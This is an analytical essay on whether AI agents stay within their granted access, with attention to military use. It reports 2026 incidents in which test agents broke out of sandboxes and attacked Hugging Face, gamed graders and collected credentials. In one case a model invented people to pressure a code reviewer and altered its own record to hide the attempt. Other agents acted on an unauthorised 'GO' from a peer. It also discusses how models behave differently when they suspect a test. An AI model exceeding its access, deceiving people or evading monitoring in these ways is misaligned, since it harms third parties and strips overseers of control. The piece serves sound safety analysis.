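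Anthropic's limits would have allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in Maven, because people there still choose the targets. The limits would have mattered if the Pentagon had next wanted Claude to select and attack targets without approval, but they were a weak barrier to that step because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, and CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that the department would never again depend on a single model.

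## Whether general agents keep within the access they are given

The dispute over Claude's contract was about who could widen an agent's access. Limits on access also work only if agents keep to them, and in 2026 some did not. In tests at OpenAI and at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models, agents attacked companies and tried to deceive people, though nobody had told them to. The tests were not military, but the models came from companies that have supplied the Pentagon.

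An agent that exceeds its access by using an opening nobody mentioned may only have misjudged what its operators wanted. Its behaviour reveals more if it breaks through a technical barrier or does something its instructions forbid, because it could have recognised those limits.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit flaws in software. In each task, an agent had to attack a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof of success. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and away from each other.

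OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that went beyond the access they were given. The agents left messages for one another on an internal server and reached the internet through it. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their tasks. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An independent investigation by METR, a group that tests AI models, and Redwood Research (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated and 700 of them had joined the attack.

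An internal OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. But when a server failed in early July, the leaders who dealt with it did not understand how important these signs were. Their staff rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were communicating again. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the runs, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

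The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most had already obtained the correct text by cheating, but they believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward by unintended means, and it doesn't require any wish for power. However, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group, which is at least a limited form of power-seeking.

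Impossible tasks seem to have made the problem much worse. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

Some agents read the messages and refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

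Commentators disagreed about what to call the incident. Transformer, an AI news site, called it "a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. OpenAI lost the ability to steer its agents for a time, which counts as loss of control under the wording of the EU's Code of Practice. The incident does not meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost.

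### A British test with the internet left on

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not have to break out of anything to get online. It also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

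In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

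On 28 July, an alert about unusual outgoing data led AISI staff to end every run and isolate the machines within an hour. The behaviour had started on 25 July, about three days before AISI noticed it.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs affected each other. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI says its model reused a credential that another company's agent had left publicly accessible.

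AISI had not told the agents to avoid real people, and a faulty prompt led some of them to think no permitted solution existed, but others behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI could not establish whether the agents knew the people were real. If an agent took the volunteer for part of the exercise, its lies are weaker evidence that it would deceive its operators. Even so, an armed agent that mistook a real town for a simulated one could do enormous damage without any hostile goal.

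Anthropic found similar cases when it reviewed its own tests. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing news site 千龙网, reports three incidents in more than 141,000 runs. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the models had not technically escaped, because someone had connected them to the internet by mistake. Two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

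Anthropic's three incidents in 141,000 runs amount to about one in 47,000, whereas AISI's agents misbehaved in about one run in 12. Differences in opportunity probably explain more of this gap than differences between the models. Every AISI agent had an open connection, while most of Anthropic's presumably had none, and a run without a connection is weak evidence of what an agent would do with one.

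### The September pause

OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after the July attack and tightened its sandboxes, but on 20 September an agent got out again. It was training on a search task and was supposed to use an offline copy of the web. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

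OpenAI based its safety case on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would notice if it did, according to the company's report, quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown then failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

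OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It decided not to restart that run. 千龙网 adds that the escape happened even though the training already penalised escapes of this kind.

OpenAI has since built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each job to shut itself down. *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the system, summarising OpenAI's own account. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new defences. According to the company's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, their findings included ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. The company acknowledges that it cannot guarantee these defences will hold against more capable models.

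Faster shutdown helps a great deal, but only after someone has noticed the problem. In the earlier example, an agent wrongly directs ten drone attacks a minute. With September's delays, it would direct 150 attacks before the alert and 1,500 after it. If staff ordered a halt as soon as the alert came, and the halt took 35 seconds, the agent would direct about six attacks after the alert. Nearly all the remaining harm would come from slow detection, which took days in both July incidents.

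### How often agents use an opening

Tests with a deliberate weakness give better rates than incidents do, because the testers know how many chances an agent had. Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports how often three Anthropic models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
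|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This large improvement suggests that capable models need not behave as they did in AISI's test. But a rate of 3.1 per cent is still high for an agent that works all day. If the agent's chance of using each opening were independent of the others, an agent that met 22 openings would have about a 50 per cent chance of using at least one.

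The figures would mean much less if the models behaved well only because they suspected a test. Let s be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects one, a the rate at which it breaks the rules when it does, and b the rate when it does not. Testers observe only the mixture:

Observed rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

If Mythos 5.2 were suspicious half of the time and never broke the rules when suspicious, it would have broken them 6.2 per cent of the time when not suspicious, twice the published figure. The gap between the two rates grows quickly as suspicion becomes more common. In a separate test, AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. If the model was suspicious equally often in the sandbox test, its rate of rule-breaking when not suspicious could be anywhere from zero to about 78 per cent.

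The upper end is an extreme case, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or changing its behaviour. Suspicion might even make a model less careful, if it thinks that nothing in a test is real. Mythos 5.2 voices suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, yet its rate is almost the same as that of Opus 5.5, so suspicion probably does not explain the whole improvement over Mythos 5. Anthropic says that the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

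Whether an agent keeps within its access depends at least as much on its setup as on the model. After July, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the model could be more than a hundred times less likely to do so when it ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI that summer came from tests with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions, not from ordinary commercial use.

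Some evidence comes from use outside testing. When a few OpenAI staff began using a model designed to work alone for long periods, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. The newsletter thezvi relays an example in which OpenAI told a model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the task instructions were to post them on the public site GitHub. The model followed the task instructions and spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could post there. Earlier models had given up at that point. The model was arguably obeying an instruction, though not the one its operators cared about most.

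### What "weakly plausible" means

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published a review of the experimental evidence, covering 19 studies of eight properties that could lead an AI system to escape control. Three authors rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold in real use. A study that failed any of these tests counted only as speculative.

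They concluded that loss of control was "weakly plausible". They reached the same verdict on six of the properties: strategic deception, reward hacking, agency, self-preservation, persuasion and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system carries the wrong goal into a new setting. They found the evidence on autonomous replication contradictory and therefore speculative. The evidence was slightly against situational awareness, which is a system's knowledge of what it is and where it is operating.

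"Weakly plausible" means that the evidence points towards a danger but has serious weaknesses, usually because the experiments were artificial. None of the labels is a probability, so a study that found deception in 60 per cent of trials and one that found it in 2 per cent could both be given this label. The sample may lean towards alarming results, because the reviewers chose some studies for their influence and negative findings attract less attention. The reviewers note that even this sample supported only a weak verdict.

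The review's evidence stops at mid-2025, and some of it now looks out of date. One model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, which casts doubt on the review's verdict on situational awareness, although the reviewers meant more by that term. Uuk and colleagues thought it might be impossible to gather realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties responsibly, since a realistic experiment would put people at risk. In the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and AISI accidentally produced such evidence, which had been missing from every study in the review. It strengthens the evidence on reward hacking and deception in particular, but it can't show how often either would happen in ordinary use.

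### Poor judgement and disobedience in war games

Language models have produced frightening results of a different kind in war games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, and no model ever chose to give in.

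The game is evidence about escalation. It gave each model the authority of a national leader and a list of options that included nuclear weapons, so a model that chose them was acting within its authority. The models also misled their opponents about what they would do next, but a leader in a crisis may do the same to help their own side, which is quite different from deceiving their own officers.

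An agent's judgement and its obedience can vary separately. Suppose that a headquarters lets an agent recommend strikes but requires an officer to approve them:

| | Stays within its permissions | Goes beyond them |
|---|---|---|
| Good judgement | Recommends holding fire, then waits | Secretly blocks a reckless order from the officer |
| Poor judgement | Recommends a nuclear strike, then waits | Forges the officer's approval for the strike |

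Payne's games can show whether a model tends to judge well or badly, but they had no superior officer for a model to disobey. Requiring an officer's approval is a reasonable safeguard against bad advice, provided the officer has time to think, but it doesn't protect against an agent that forges the approval. An agent that secretly blocks a reckless order might save lives, but its commanders would no longer control it.

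In a more informative game, researchers would tell the agent that nuclear use needs an officer's approval, have the officer refuse, and leave the agent a way around the refusal. They could then count bad recommendations and forged approvals separately. A model might make many bad recommendations but forge no approvals, which would make it a dangerous adviser but would not mean it had escaped control.

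### How far the results apply to armed forces

The incidents are most relevant to offensive cyber operations, where an agent would work under conditions much like those of the July tests. Its operators would have to remove or weaken the filters that stop it from hacking. They would want it to persist when an obvious route failed, and they might set it a task that turned out to be impossible, such as finding a file the enemy had already deleted. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction came from an ordinary commercial setup, so an army could not assume it would get the same reduction.

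A battlefield network would also contain messages from people who want the agent to misbehave. In July, an agent accepted "GO" from another agent that had no authority to give it. An enemy who learned how a force's agents communicate could try to send them unauthorized orders in the same way. Conflicting orders from an agent's own side could also confuse it.

Oversight would probably be weaker in war. AISI and OpenAI could shut down their own machines, and a volunteer who had time to read the malicious code caught the worst of the British attempts. But a central halt order would not reach ECHOTRIBBLE's agents on an air-gapped network. This fits Kempkey and colleagues' worry that war makes failures harder to stop.

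Other military uses are much less like the tests. A model that summarises reports or answers questions about targets in Maven has fewer ways to act, and a person still has to order the strike. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so an agent that left its sandbox might reach less of the outside world, though what it did reach could be more dangerous. Armies can also tell an agent explicitly what is off limits, which AISI had not done. None of the agents in these incidents controlled a drone, a jammer or any other weapon, and the rates in the sandbox tests can't be assumed to apply to systems that do.

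Army Cyber Command plans to loosen its guardrails as its agents prove reliable. But if the Pentagon switches to another supplier's model or installs a more capable version, the months of good behaviour that justified wider access may say little about how the new model will behave. AISI found the same weakness in its own practice. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.
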